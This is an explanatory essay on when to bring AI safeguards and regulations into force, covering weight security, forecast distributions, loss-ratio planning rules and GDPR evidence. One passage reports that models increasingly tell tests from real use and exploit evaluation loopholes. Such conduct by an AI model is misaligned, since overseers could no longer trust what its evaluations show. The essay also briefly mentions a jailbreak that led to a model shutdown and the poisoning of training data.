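# The Costs of Acting Too Early and Too Late on AI Safeguards and Regulation

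## Two ways to mistime a safeguard

AI safeguards are protective measures that AI developers adopt, such as filters on what a model will answer, limits on who may use it, and security against theft. Governments can require these measures by law or add other rules. Many safeguards and rules guard against abilities that AI systems do not yet have, or may not have, and nobody knows when a given ability will arrive. A measure can therefore take effect too early, when it burdens developers and users without protecting anyone, or too late, after the danger has arrived. For any given forecast, lowering the chance of one error raises the chance of the other.

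Work on securing model weights has to begin long before the need is certain. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In 2024 the research organisation RAND described five levels of security for weights. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), means defences that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, is now drafting a standard for that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The first draft covers only what a company must plan years ahead: shielded buildings, chips with security features that take manufacturers years to develop, and a vetted staff.

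They mainly have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If that happens on schedule, the protection may well not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, judges it likely that on the default path the industry will reach automated research before it reaches SL5. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that if national security depended on this protection tomorrow, the United States would still be years away from having it. But if automated research comes much later, or never, companies will have paid for fortified sites they did not need. Working inside them would also slow research. The draft caps the data that can leave the rooms holding the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several sites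 may be infeasible under that cap.

### Thresholds and crossing dates

A *dangerous capability threshold* is a stated level of AI ability, such as being able to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, above which whoever sets the threshold thinks stronger protection is needed. The *crossing date* is the unknown date on which an AI system first reaches that level. A *safeguard* is a protective measure that a developer takes. A *restriction* is any safeguard or legal rule that limits what people can build, release or use. A measure is *premature* if it is in force before the crossing date and *belated* if it comes into force after it. The *lead time* is the number of months from the decision to act until the measure is in force.

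On these definitions, almost every measure is premature or late, since hardly any will take effect on exactly the right day. Being a month early may be well worth it to be ready, but being three years early may not be. A premature measure is not necessarily a mistake. A household whose home never burns down was not foolish to insure it, and a timing decision should be judged by what the decision-maker could know at the time.

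Thresholds are based on what AI systems can do, but harm depends on their use, which can lag behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, shows that this lag varies a good deal by field. Software developers took up AI coding assistants widely within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. A rule may therefore be premature if uptake is slower than expected, or too weak if uptake is faster.

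People may also not notice when a model crosses the threshold. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that any model had crossed the threshold either, so it is still hard to say whether the safeguards were premature. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

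### Reading a forecast as a distribution

A forecast of a single date leaves out most of what a planner needs. Two people can both forecast 2028 even if one is sure to within a few months and the other won't rule out next spring or 2040. A fuller forecast gives a probability for each possible date.

The *median* of such a forecast is the date by which the crossing has a 50% chance of having happened. The chance is 10% by the 10th percentile and 90% by the 90th, and the span between those two dates is the 80% interval. The *early tail* covers outcomes in which the crossing comes much sooner than the median, and the *late tail* covers those in which it comes much later.

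In this invented example, a threshold has a median crossing date 24 months from today and an 80% interval of 9 to 64 months. The interval extends 15 months before the median and 40 months after it because the example uses a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Forecast errors multiply instead of adding, so the crossing is as likely to take less than half the median time as more than twice that time. A single parameter, sigma, sets the width. Here it is about 0.765, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides the waiting time by about 2.15.

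The chance that the crossing comes within *t* months is

Φ( ln(*t* / 24) / 0.765 ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For 12 months, ln(12/24) is −0.693. Dividing by 0.765 gives −0.906, and Φ of that is 0.18, an 18% chance. Going the other way, the date at a chosen percentile is 24 × e^(0.765*z*), where *z* is the bell-curve value for that percentile. At the 10th percentile *z* is −1.28 and the result is 9 months. At the 90th it is +1.28 and the result is 64.

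| Months from today | Chance the crossing has come | The same, with a 20% chance that it never comes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 10% | 8% |
| 12 | 18% | 15% |
| 24 | 50% | 40% |
| 36 | 70% | 56% |
| 64 | 90% | 72% |

On this curve, the crossing is most likely to happen around month 13. The median is month 24, and the average is month 32 because a few very late crossings pull it up. A measure that takes effect at the median comes too late half the time. Whether to aim earlier or later than that depends on how the harm from acting too early compares with the harm from acting too late.

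The last column allows for the possibility that the threshold is never crossed, which a plain lognormal rules out. It sets aside a 20% probability for "never", a figure that is also invented, and scales down the rest. The 10th percentile moves only from 9 months to 10, while the median moves from 24 months to 31. There is no longer a 90th percentile, because there is no date by which the crossing is 90% likely. Someone who doubts that a capability will ever arrive therefore has good reason to revise the late part of the forecast, but much less reason to relax about the next year.

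How fat the tails should be depends on evidence about AI progress, which experts interpret differently. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, present four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its rapid pace, or accelerates until AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. The OECD considers all four plausible and assigns them no probabilities. It compares a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. A threshold beyond such a plateau should be counted under "never", or at least far out in the late tail.

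The chance that AI abilities arrive early rests largely on the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction. Abilities can also jump without any general acceleration. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, though one might have expected gradual improvement as models grew.

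### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

A safeguard can come too early or too late. Under some current rules, the duties that apply to a model depend on how much computing power was used to train it. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by using more computing power each time it answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. A rule that fitted the technology when legislators wrote it may therefore come to miss the models that matter. Waiting has risks too, because major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement,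 while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. Some late decisions cannot be corrected, since nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them for anyone to download.

An earlier edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the risk of acting early more mildly, as the chance that measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". It was starker about waiting, which could make mitigation impossible if AI abilities leapt suddenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's government, adopted the 2025 wording as part of its foundations. The 2026 wording adds *entrenchment*, the tendency of a rule, or of an unregulated practice, to become hard to change once it is in place. If a government can repeal an unnecessary rule after a year, the inconvenience ends then, but an entrenched rule goes on causing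 it.

A measure can be too early in two senses. It can come before the danger does, which is what "premature" means above, or it can come before anyone knows how to make it work, in which case it may be too early even on the day people need it. For example, the SL5 draft requires laboratories to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but Thiergart and colleagues state that the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. More time before the crossing date would help with that problem, but a better forecast of the date would not.

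### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge described an earlier form of the evidence dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that societies can easily steer a technology while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) sets out Collingridge's example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but could not have foreseen air pollution or leaded petrol. Decades later everyone knew about the pollution, but cities, industries and habits had grown up around the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the difficulty of late control to groups that form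 around a technology and want it to continue.

In describing the evidence dilemma, Bengio and colleagues warn that waiting leaves people unprotected, whereas Collingridge's concern is that it makes the eventual remedy more expensive. Both can be true of the same delay.

Collingridge advised preferring *corrigible* decisions, ones where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Writers on responsible innovation have taken up this advice and the dilemma itself, but *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) argues that they undervalue his other remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment, and making systems less sensitive to error.

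Croy found a gap in the advice. Corrigibility costs money, so a planner has to decide how much of it to buy, but if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it either. The underlying disagreement is about probability. Collingridge held that decisions about a young technology are made under ignorance, where no one can put meaningful odds on outcomes. On that view, the table above is falsely precise. Croy replied that prediction comes in degrees. The electric car was also new in 1990, yet people could forecast its consequences far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Giving a probability distribution for a crossing date assumes that AI is more like the electric car, at least predictable enough that a wide spread of dates is better than none.

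Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) applied the dilemma to AI in *Both Eyes Open*, a game-theoretic model of companies racing for a new capability while regulators watch them. Whether regulation helps in their model depends heavily on the risk of disaster and the speed a company gains by skipping safety work, both of which are highly uncertain while the technology is young. They call it "over-regulation" when regulators slow companies down although the risk is low. The term concerns the size of a risk rather than its timing, so a rule against a grave danger that is still five years off is premature but not over-regulation in the long run.

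### Preparing, bringing into force, lifting

Arguments about whether to act "now" often mix up the decisions to prepare a measure, bring it into force, and lift it. Each decision has its own best date and its own downsides.

The SL5 Task Force separates preparing for SL5 from putting it into use. It wants laboratories to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues call this preserving "optionality", which is close to what Collingridge meant by keeping options open. In the running example, suppose preparation takes 24 months and switching on takes another six. A developer who starts from nothing today has the protection in force at month 30, and the chance that the crossing comes first is about 61%. For a developer who has already prepared and gives the order today, that chance is 3.5%.

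The prepared developer can also wait for news, because a decision would take effect in only six months. Waiting still costs money, since the developer must pay for buildings and staff even if they aren't fully used. But most of the burden on research begins only when the isolated network goes live. Someone can therefore consistently favour early preparation and oppose early restriction, and a dispute between "act now" and "wait" may be about different decisions. Legislators can likewise train inspectors and write testing standards long before any legal duty applies to companies.

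A measure takes effect either on a calendar date or whenever a *trigger* appears, meaning an observed sign such as a test result. Many developers' "if-then" commitments use triggers.

Decisions about lifting restrictions get the least attention. The crossing date is of little help with them, because AI systems do not usually lose an ability once they have it. A government might lift a restriction because defences have improved, because the threshold turned out to be in the wrong place, or because the original fear was unfounded. Lifting it too early leaves people exposed, just as introducing it too late does, and a restriction kept too long continues to impose burdens without any benefit.

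In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #173* that officials gave a jailbreak, a way round a model's safety limits, as their reason, and that Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed it. He argued that Anthropic could never meet that condition, because the supposed jailbreak consisted of asking the model to fix faulty code, and a model that repairs security flaws well inevitably reveals them. A week into the shutdown, he put the odds of it ending by 1 July at slightly below even. The government later lifted its restrictions on Fable, according to IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* (2026).

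## How the ratio of the two costs sets a planning date

Someone who has a forecast of the crossing date still has to pick a date for the measure. When being late costs more than being early, the best date is before the forecast's median. A short formula gives how far before, using the forecast and the *loss ratio* R, which is the cost of a month of being late divided by the cost of a month of being early. If a month without a safeguard after the crossing does nine times as much damage as a month of having the safeguard too soon, R is 9.

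### The yes/no case

Suppose a developer only has to decide whether to adopt a safeguard, and the question of when does not arise. The chance that people will need it is *p*. Adopting a safeguard that nobody needs costs 1 unit, and failing to adopt one that people do need costs R units. The expected loss is then 1 − *p* from adopting it and *p*R from not adopting it. Adopting is better when *p*R is greater than 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

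*p* > 1/(1 + R).

When R is 1, the developer should act if the danger is more likely than not. When R is 9, a 10% chance is enough, and when R is 99, a 1% chance is enough.

Doctors face the same choice when a diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer's rule, described in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), is to treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, H is the net harm of treating one who does not, and B/H corresponds to R. Doctors have not used the rule widely, because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they work with.

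The cost of being late is a net cost because a safeguard still burdens people after the crossing, just as treatment has side effects for sick patients too. Suppose a safeguard imposes 1 unit of burden a month whenever it is on, and prevents 10 units of harm a month once the danger exists. Leaving it off for a month after the crossing allows 10 units of harm but saves 1 unit of burden, so the net cost of being late is 9 and R is 9. The threshold of 1/(1 + 9) equals the monthly burden divided by the monthly harm prevented, and those two numbers may be easier to estimate.

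A safeguard also prevents less harm than the threat causes. If the same safeguard stops only half of the harm, it prevents 5 units a month, R falls to 4, and the threshold rises to 20%. If it stops a tenth, its benefit only equals its burden and R is zero, so even certain danger would not justify it. A grave threat therefore does not guarantee a high R. The screening of incoming data in the SL5 draft may have a low R with today's detection methods.

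### From a probability to a date

Choosing a date means making the yes/no decision over and over, once for each month. Write F(*s*) for the chance that the crossing has come by date *s*, *c_e* for the cost of a month early and *c_l* for the cost of a month late. A planner who has pencilled in *s* can consider putting it off by one month. If the crossing has not yet come, which has probability 1 − F(*s*), the delay saves *c_e*. If it has come, the delay costs *c_l*. Waiting pays as long as the expected saving is the larger of the two. The chance that the crossing has come rises with time, so the saving shrinks and the risk grows until they balance:

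*c_e* × (1 − F(*s*)) = *c_l* × F(*s*), and so F(*s*) = *c_e*/(*c_e* + *c_l*) = 1/(1 + R).

More formally, with *T* for the crossing date, the expected loss is

L(*s*) = *c_e* × E[max(*T* − *s*, 0)] + *c_l* × E[max(*s* − *T*, 0)],

where E means the average over the forecast. The slope of L is *c_l* F(*s*) − *c_e* (1 − F(*s*)). This slope starts negative and never decreases as *s* gets later, so the date at which it reaches zero has the lowest expected loss.

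The best date is therefore the one by which the forecast gives a 1/(1 + R) chance of crossing. For the running example, with its median of 24 months and 80% interval of 9 to 64 months, the dates are:

| Loss ratio R | Chance of crossing at which to act | Planning date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 (a month early costs four times as much as a month late) | 80% | month 46 |
| 1 | 50% | month 24 |
| 4 | 20% | month 12.6 |
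| 9 | 10% | month 9 |
| 19 | 5% | month 6.8 |

If each month early counts as 1 unit of loss and R is 9, planning for month 9 has an expected loss of about 26 units, nearly all of it from being early. Planning for the median has an expected loss of about 57 units, compared with about 32 for bringing the measure into force today. At this R, aiming for the median, the most natural date in the forecast, is much worse than ignoring the forecast and acting at once.

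The formula comes from inventory theory, where it is used to work out how many copies a newspaper seller should stock. A seller who buys a paper for $5 and sells it for $7 loses $2 on each missed sale and $5 on each copy left over. The best number to stock is the one that gives a 2/(2 + 5), or 29%, chance of meeting all demand. If demand averages 50 copies with a standard deviation of 20, that is about 39 copies. In 1888 Edgeworth studied a similar problem, how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals. In experiments, people playing the seller order too close to average demand, and a planner with the same habit would set dates too close to the median.

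The econometrician Clive Granger brought unequal costs into forecasting in 1969 with *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*. He pointed out that in business and economics, a forecast that is too high often has a different cost from one that is equally too low, although standard theory assumed the two costs were the same. He suggested adding a fixed amount to the forecast to account for this. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, showed that the right amount depends on how uncertain the forecast is at the time. When costs are linear, as they are here, their method is to choose the date at which the cumulative probability reaches *c_e*/(*c_e* + *c_l*), which works for a forecast of any shape.

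When R is above 1, becoming less sure of the date is a reason to act sooner, even if the median stays the same. In the running example, the median is 24 months, R is 9, and the planning date is month 9. Halving sigma, the parameter that sets the forecast's width, moves the planning date to about month 15, while doubling it instead moves the date to about month 3.

Retailers use the same rule on delivery dates. Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*, tested forecasts on more than five million order records. One forecasting method flagged 79.4% of late deliveries, up from 3.8%, when they paired it with a rule that picks a percentile according to the costs of the two errors, with late errors weighted more heavily.

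Forecasts of advanced AI are far less certain, and for them the choice of percentile can matter more than the choice of forecaster. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives two such forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 10% chance that it would come within a year. Ord's median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, with a 10% chance that it would come within three years. The two are forecasting different things, and neither is a specific dangerous capability threshold. Still, their medians are eight years apart, while their 10% points, around 2027 and 2029, are only two years apart. Planners with an R of 9 would do nearly the same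 thing whichever forecast they believed.

### Lead time

The planning date is the date the measure should be in force, so work on it must begin one lead time earlier. A planner should therefore start when the chance of a crossing within the lead time reaches 1/(1 + R). As months pass without a crossing, the relevant chance becomes that of a crossing in the next stretch of time, given that none has happened yet.

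With R at 9, the measure should be in force when the chance of a crossing reaches 10%, which is month 9 in the running example. If the lead time is six months, the developer can wait until month 3 to start. If it is 12 months, the developer should have started three months ago, since the chance of a crossing within a year is 18%. Starting today would put the measure in force at month 12 and raise the expected loss by only about 5% compared with month 9. With a lead time of 24 months, the measure would not be in force until the median crossing date, which more than doubles the expected loss, and each further month of delay adds about 4 units.

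A planner who is unsure of R can run the rule backwards and ask how large R has to be for starting today to be right:

| Lead time | Chance that the crossing comes first | Start today if R is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 3.5% | 28 |
| 12 months | 18% | 4.5 |
| 18 months | 35% | 1.8 |
| 24 months | 50% | 1 |
| 30 months | 61% | 0.6 |

This form is often more useful because it only requires judging whether R is above or below some number. The 30-month row fits a developer starting SL5 work from nothing. That developer can justify waiting only by arguing that a month of having the protection before it is needed costs at least 1.6 times as much as a month of lacking it once it is needed. Major laws also take years, so the case for starting to draft them does not need a high R.

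*Radical Optionality* argues that the institutional capacity to govern AI takes a long time to build, so waiting for the uncertainty to clear may leave too little time. It concludes that building this capacity now is justified whether one is hopeful or pessimistic about the technology. The lead-time rule supports the same conclusion, provided that preparation costs much less than enforcement. If preparation is the expensive part, as with fortified buildings, the planner has to count its cost in *c_e* from the day the money is spent, which weakens the case for starting immediately.

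### One large loss and the hazard rate

So far we have assumed that every month of lateness does the same damage. That assumption fits harms that continue for as long as people lack protection, such as a steady stream of AI-assisted fraud. It does not fit the theft of a model's weights, because a thief has to succeed only once and better security afterward cannot undo the theft.

Suppose instead that the first unprotected crossing does a single loss K and that further delay adds nothing. By waiting one more month, the developer saves *c_e* and risks K. The chance of losing K is the *hazard rate*, the probability per unit of time that the crossing comes now, given that it hasn't come already. The developer should act when the hazard rate multiplied by K reaches *c_e*, or

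hazard rate = *c_e*/K.

If a year of being early costs 1 and K is 20, the developer should act when the hazard reaches 5% a year. In the running example, this happens at about month 3. The chance that the crossing has come by then is only about 0.3%, but the hazard rises quickly to about 21% a year by month 6 and peaks at about 52% a year shortly after the median.

The rule works only while the hazard is rising. Suppose the hazard starts at 10% a year, falls to 5% after three years and keeps falling. The formula gives year three, which is the worst possible start date, because the developer is unprotected through the most dangerous years and bears the cost of the safeguard only once the danger is smaller. Any other future start date has a similar defect, because a safeguard that would be worth its cost next year is worth it even more now, when the hazard is higher. If it isn't worth its cost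 now, it never will be. The best choice is therefore to start either now or never, and the planner can decide which by comparing the cost of being early over the whole expected wait with K times the total chance of a crossing. The same is true if the hazard is constant.

The hazard could realistically fall over time. Someone might think that AI developers will either reach a threshold soon by scaling up present methods or hit a plateau. Each year without a crossing then makes the plateau more likely. In the running example, the hazard at month 64 is about 43% a year on the plain curve, but about 12% if there is a 20% chance that developers never cross the threshold.

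"Now or never" also assumes that a safeguard, once adopted, stays until the crossing. If the developer can lift it, it makes sense to have it in force while the hazard is above *c_e*/K and remove it when the hazard falls below that level. Early adoption is therefore more attractive when a safeguard is easy to remove, which is one reason to care whether rules become entrenched.

Since the 1970s, economists have studied catastrophes, mostly environmental ones, whose probability depends on a stock that the planner controls, such as accumulated pollution. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes this literature and, for AI, adds a second stock, safety knowledge, which lowers the probability of disaster. Developers build this knowledge with the same computing power that they use to advance their models. In economic models like these, the planner's choices change the forecast.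 The simpler rules here take the forecast as given, so they fit protection against theft or misuse better than they fit a cap on training runs, which is meant to delay the crossing date.

### Costs that grow

Assuming that each month of delay costs the same is convenient but may be badly wrong. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that where AI systems are closely connected to one another and to the rest of society, failures can cascade, and the costs of delay often multiply while those of early intervention only add up. On that view, "delay can be orders of magnitude costlier than early intervention".

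The planner still compares what another month of waiting saves with what it risks, but the risk now depends on how late the measure might already be. Suppose that in the running example the first month late costs the same as a month early, and each additional month late costs steadily more, so that the tenth costs ten times as much as the first. The best date is then about month 13, almost the same as for a constant R of 4. A planner who considered only the first month of lateness would set R at 1 and plan for month 24.

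Growing costs also make uncertainty more important. Christoffersen and Diebold show that if the forecast is a bell curve and costs rise roughly linearly on one side and exponentially on the other, the best date moves away from the average in proportion to the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the costs of lateness compound at about 10% a month. With a standard deviation of 10 months, the best date is five months before the average, and with a standard deviation of 20 months, it is 20 months before. Under linear costs, doubling the standard deviation only doubles the shift.

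Some costs of acting late level off, though, and some costs of acting early grow. A premature rule that companies have built their business around may be harder to remove in its third year than in its first. The calculation should therefore allow both cost curves to bend.

### Crossings that may never come

If AI may never reach the threshold, the probability of a crossing levels off below 100%, and the rule gives no date when 1/(1 + R) is above that level. In the version of the running example with a 20% chance of "never", the crossing probability cannot exceed 80%, so a planner with an R below 1/4 should never bring the measure into force based on the forecast. A planner with an R of 9 hardly has to move the date.

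A sceptic who gives a capability an 8% chance of ever arriving should do nothing if R is 9, because the probability never reaches the required 10%. If R is 19, the sceptic should plan for it, because the required probability is 5% and the forecast eventually reaches that. The sceptic and the worried planner can therefore both reason soundly and still disagree about whether to act, but they can also agree on a measure with a low enough burden.

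### Relying on the early tail

When R is high, the decision depends on the 10th or 5th percentile of the forecast, which is the part forecasters know least about. The retailer's forecasts rest on millions of past deliveries, whereas AI forecasters have no past crossings to draw on for most of the thresholds that matter.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the state of the field. Nobody can check how well forecasters predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, because it is a single event that has not happened. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". In one survey, asking about the full automation of labour instead of AI that can do most professions moved researchers' median answer by more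 than 69 years. The review rates the direction in which forecasts have moved as a robust signal and specific predicted dates as a weak one.

The shape of the curve can matter as much as its median. The running example uses a lognormal curve, which gives almost no chance of a crossing in the first three months. A constant hazard with the same median of 24 months would move the 10th percentile from month 9 to between months 3 and 4. Few forecasters could say with confidence which shape is right, so a planner can check the answer against several plausible curves. If all of them put the chance of a crossing within the lead time well above 1/(1 + R), the planner does not need to know the tail precisely. If some put it above that threshold and others below, the formula can't settle the decision, and a more exact value of R would not help.

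### Counting caution twice

The formula assumes that forecasters report what they believe and that the costs enter only through R. But forecasters are often cautious and know how planners will use their numbers. Some may name an early date because they think society should be ready by then.

Suppose a forecaster holds the beliefs of the running example, judges R to be 9, and reports "month 9". A planner mistakes month 9 for the median, assumes the same width, and applies an R of 9 again. This gives a planning date of about month 3.4. By the forecaster's beliefs, the chance of a crossing by then is about 0.5%. The planner is therefore acting as if a month late cost about 190 times as much as a month early, although both of them used a ratio of 9.

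Forecasters can also err in the other direction. *Broad Timelines* remarks that most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. Forecasters may prefer to name a later year to avoid such complaints. A public planning date has the same problem. With an R of 9, the planner expects to be early nine times out of ten, and anyone who mistakes the planning date for a prediction will think the planner was wrong each of those times.

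Decision-makers should apply the costs of acting too early or too late only once, when they set the planning date. In *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (1999), Granger concluded that forecasters generally need to supply the whole distribution, since a single number suits only a narrow range of costs. For AI, this means asking forecasters for percentiles, or for the chance of crossing a threshold by each of several dates, and leaving decision-makers to weigh the errors.

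Djulbegovic and colleagues found a less obvious form of double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent. For example, a patient "has" a recurrent blood clot only once a scan shows a new clot. A doctor who includes that clot in both the probability of disease and the harm of leaving it untreated counts it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the underlying condition as certain and asking how high the risk of a clot must be to justify the drug, given the drug's own harm and the share of clots it prevents. Planners can make the same mistake with AI if they define a threshold by its consequences. The probability of reaching a threshold such as "able to cause a mass-casualty attack that existing defences would not stop" already includes a judgement about how well the defences work. If planners then reduce the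 cost of lateness because the defences might work anyway, they count the defences twice, this time in favour of delay.

Several organisations can also double count the chance of an early arrival between them. Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society should hedge more against an early arrival, but that people who already work professionally on AI risk are hedging strongly and may even be betting on it. A funder who adds an early-arrival project to a portfolio that already leans that way is counting the same possibility again. People also disagree about how much weight a late arrival deserves.

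### When R is uncertain

Estimates of the two costs are rough, and reasonable people may differ about R by a factor of ten. How much this matters depends on which values of R are in dispute. In the running example, doubling R from 1 to 2 moves the planning date from month 24 to month 17. The date moves to month 12.6 when R is 4, 9.4 when R is 8, and 7.3 when R is 16. People who disagree about whether R is 8 or 16 therefore have dates about two months apart, and their time would probably be better spent on the lead time. But if they disagree about whether R is 1/4 or 4, their dates are nearly three years apart.

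Underestimating R can also raise the expected loss more than overestimating it. If R is 9 and the planner thinks it is 1, the measure comes into force at month 24 and the expected loss is 121% higher than it need be. If R is 1 and the planner thinks it is 9, the loss is 32% higher. This favours erring towards a high R, but only if the true value is at least 1. If a month early costs four times as much as a month late, planning for month 9 more than doubles the loss compared with planning for month 46.

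Estimates of R may tend to be too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the harms of being unprepared are vivid and easy to attribute, while the costs of premature rules are diffuse and delayed, and nobody can count the innovations never pursued. It also warns that an appeal to unequal costs can justify almost any level of precautionary spending if taken to extremes. The formula has the same weakness, because as R grows without limit, the threshold probability for any proposed measure goes to zero and its planning date moves towards today.

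The best protection is to estimate R separately for each measure. The same review argues that policies on dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, and it weighs the cost of being caught unprepared against the cost of building the capacity to evaluate AI systems too soon. That capacity is useful whenever advanced AI arrives, so *c_e* is low and R is high. The review argues that aggressive near-term safety requirements, however, make sense only if timelines are short. A high R for evaluation capacity is therefore not evidence of a high R for these requirements, or the reverse.

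A planner who is unsure of R should average each cost and then take the ratio, because averaging the planning dates gives the wrong answer. The best date also depends on which cost is uncertain. Suppose R is equally likely to be 1 or 19, which give planning dates of month 24 and month 6.8, with a midpoint of about month 15. If only the cost of being late is uncertain, its average is 10 times the cost of being early, and the best date is about month 9. If only the cost of being early is uncertain, the ratio of the average costs is 1.9, and the best date is about month 18.

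## What restrictions cost when they come too early

To set a planning date, a decision-maker needs a figure for *c_e*, the cost of imposing a rule one month too early. During that month, people spend time and money complying, and they go without things they would otherwise have made or used. If the rule is hard to remove, these losses continue even after it is clear that the rule came too soon.

Most of the costs of the European Union's AI Act can still only be forecast, because its main duties, on "high-risk" AI systems, do not apply until December 2027. Economists have, however, measured the effects of an earlier EU law on personal data and of Italy's short ban on ChatGPT. Neither was about dangerous capabilities, but both are evidence of how developers respond to restrictions.

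### GDPR and the apps nobody launched

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies handle the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. The EU passed it in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Developers must have users' consent to process their data, must keep the data secure, and must let users see or delete it. Fines can reach 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

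In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. In the year around GDPR's introduction, 1.4 million apps disappeared, about 1.1 million more than usual. Quarterly launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. Using a model of how people choose between apps, they estimate that if launches stayed that low, the value consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32%.

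That estimate comes from the apps that developers never launched. The apps they withdrew had only about 3% of the market between them. A developer with a live app knows what it earns and withdraws it only if that is less than the cost of complying, so the withdrawn apps tend to be ones that few people use. A developer deciding whether to build a new app has to guess what it will earn. If developers guessed well, the law would deter them only from building apps that would have failed. If they could not predict success at all, halving the number of new apps would also halve the number of successful ones.

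Janßen and colleagues tested this by comparing the fall in launches with the fall in use of the new apps. Usage, relative to the size of the market, fell by 45.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 47.2% fall in launches. The number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by slightly less, 40%, so developers seem to know something about their prospects. A regulator who expects a rule to stop only marginal projects assumes that people can tell in advance which projects are marginal, and in this market they mostly couldn't.

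It is harder to show that the law caused all this. A good test would compare apps under the law with apps outside it, but Janßen and colleagues could not find any that were clearly outside. In the year after GDPR, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared. The figure ranged from 37.7% to 50% in six non-EU countries, such as Japan and India, that they chose as culturally or linguistically distinct from the EU. Either the law affected developers everywhere, as they believe, or apps were disappearing for some other reason.

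Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed that Google, rather than GDPR, caused the loss of apps from its store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical version, and in 2018 it began the first large removal of outdated apps in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day in late March, almost two months before GDPR took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed.

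Janßen and colleagues had noted that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as those requesting none, and that the apps that disappeared had received few updates. They read both facts as signs that developers were declining to pay for compliance. But a purge of outdated apps would also remove apps with few updates, and Google had been threatening since early 2017 to remove apps that took sensitive data without a privacy policy. Both facts are therefore consistent with either explanation.

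The evidence on app launches is better. By late 2018 launches had roughly halved in Apple's store too. A clean-up by Google can't explain that, though a worldwide slowdown in app development might. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Those shares are well below the estimated loss of a third of existing apps and half of new launches, although the survey only reached developers who had stayed in business. GDPR very probably did discourage new apps, but the 47.2% fall in launches is best treated as an upper limit on its effect.

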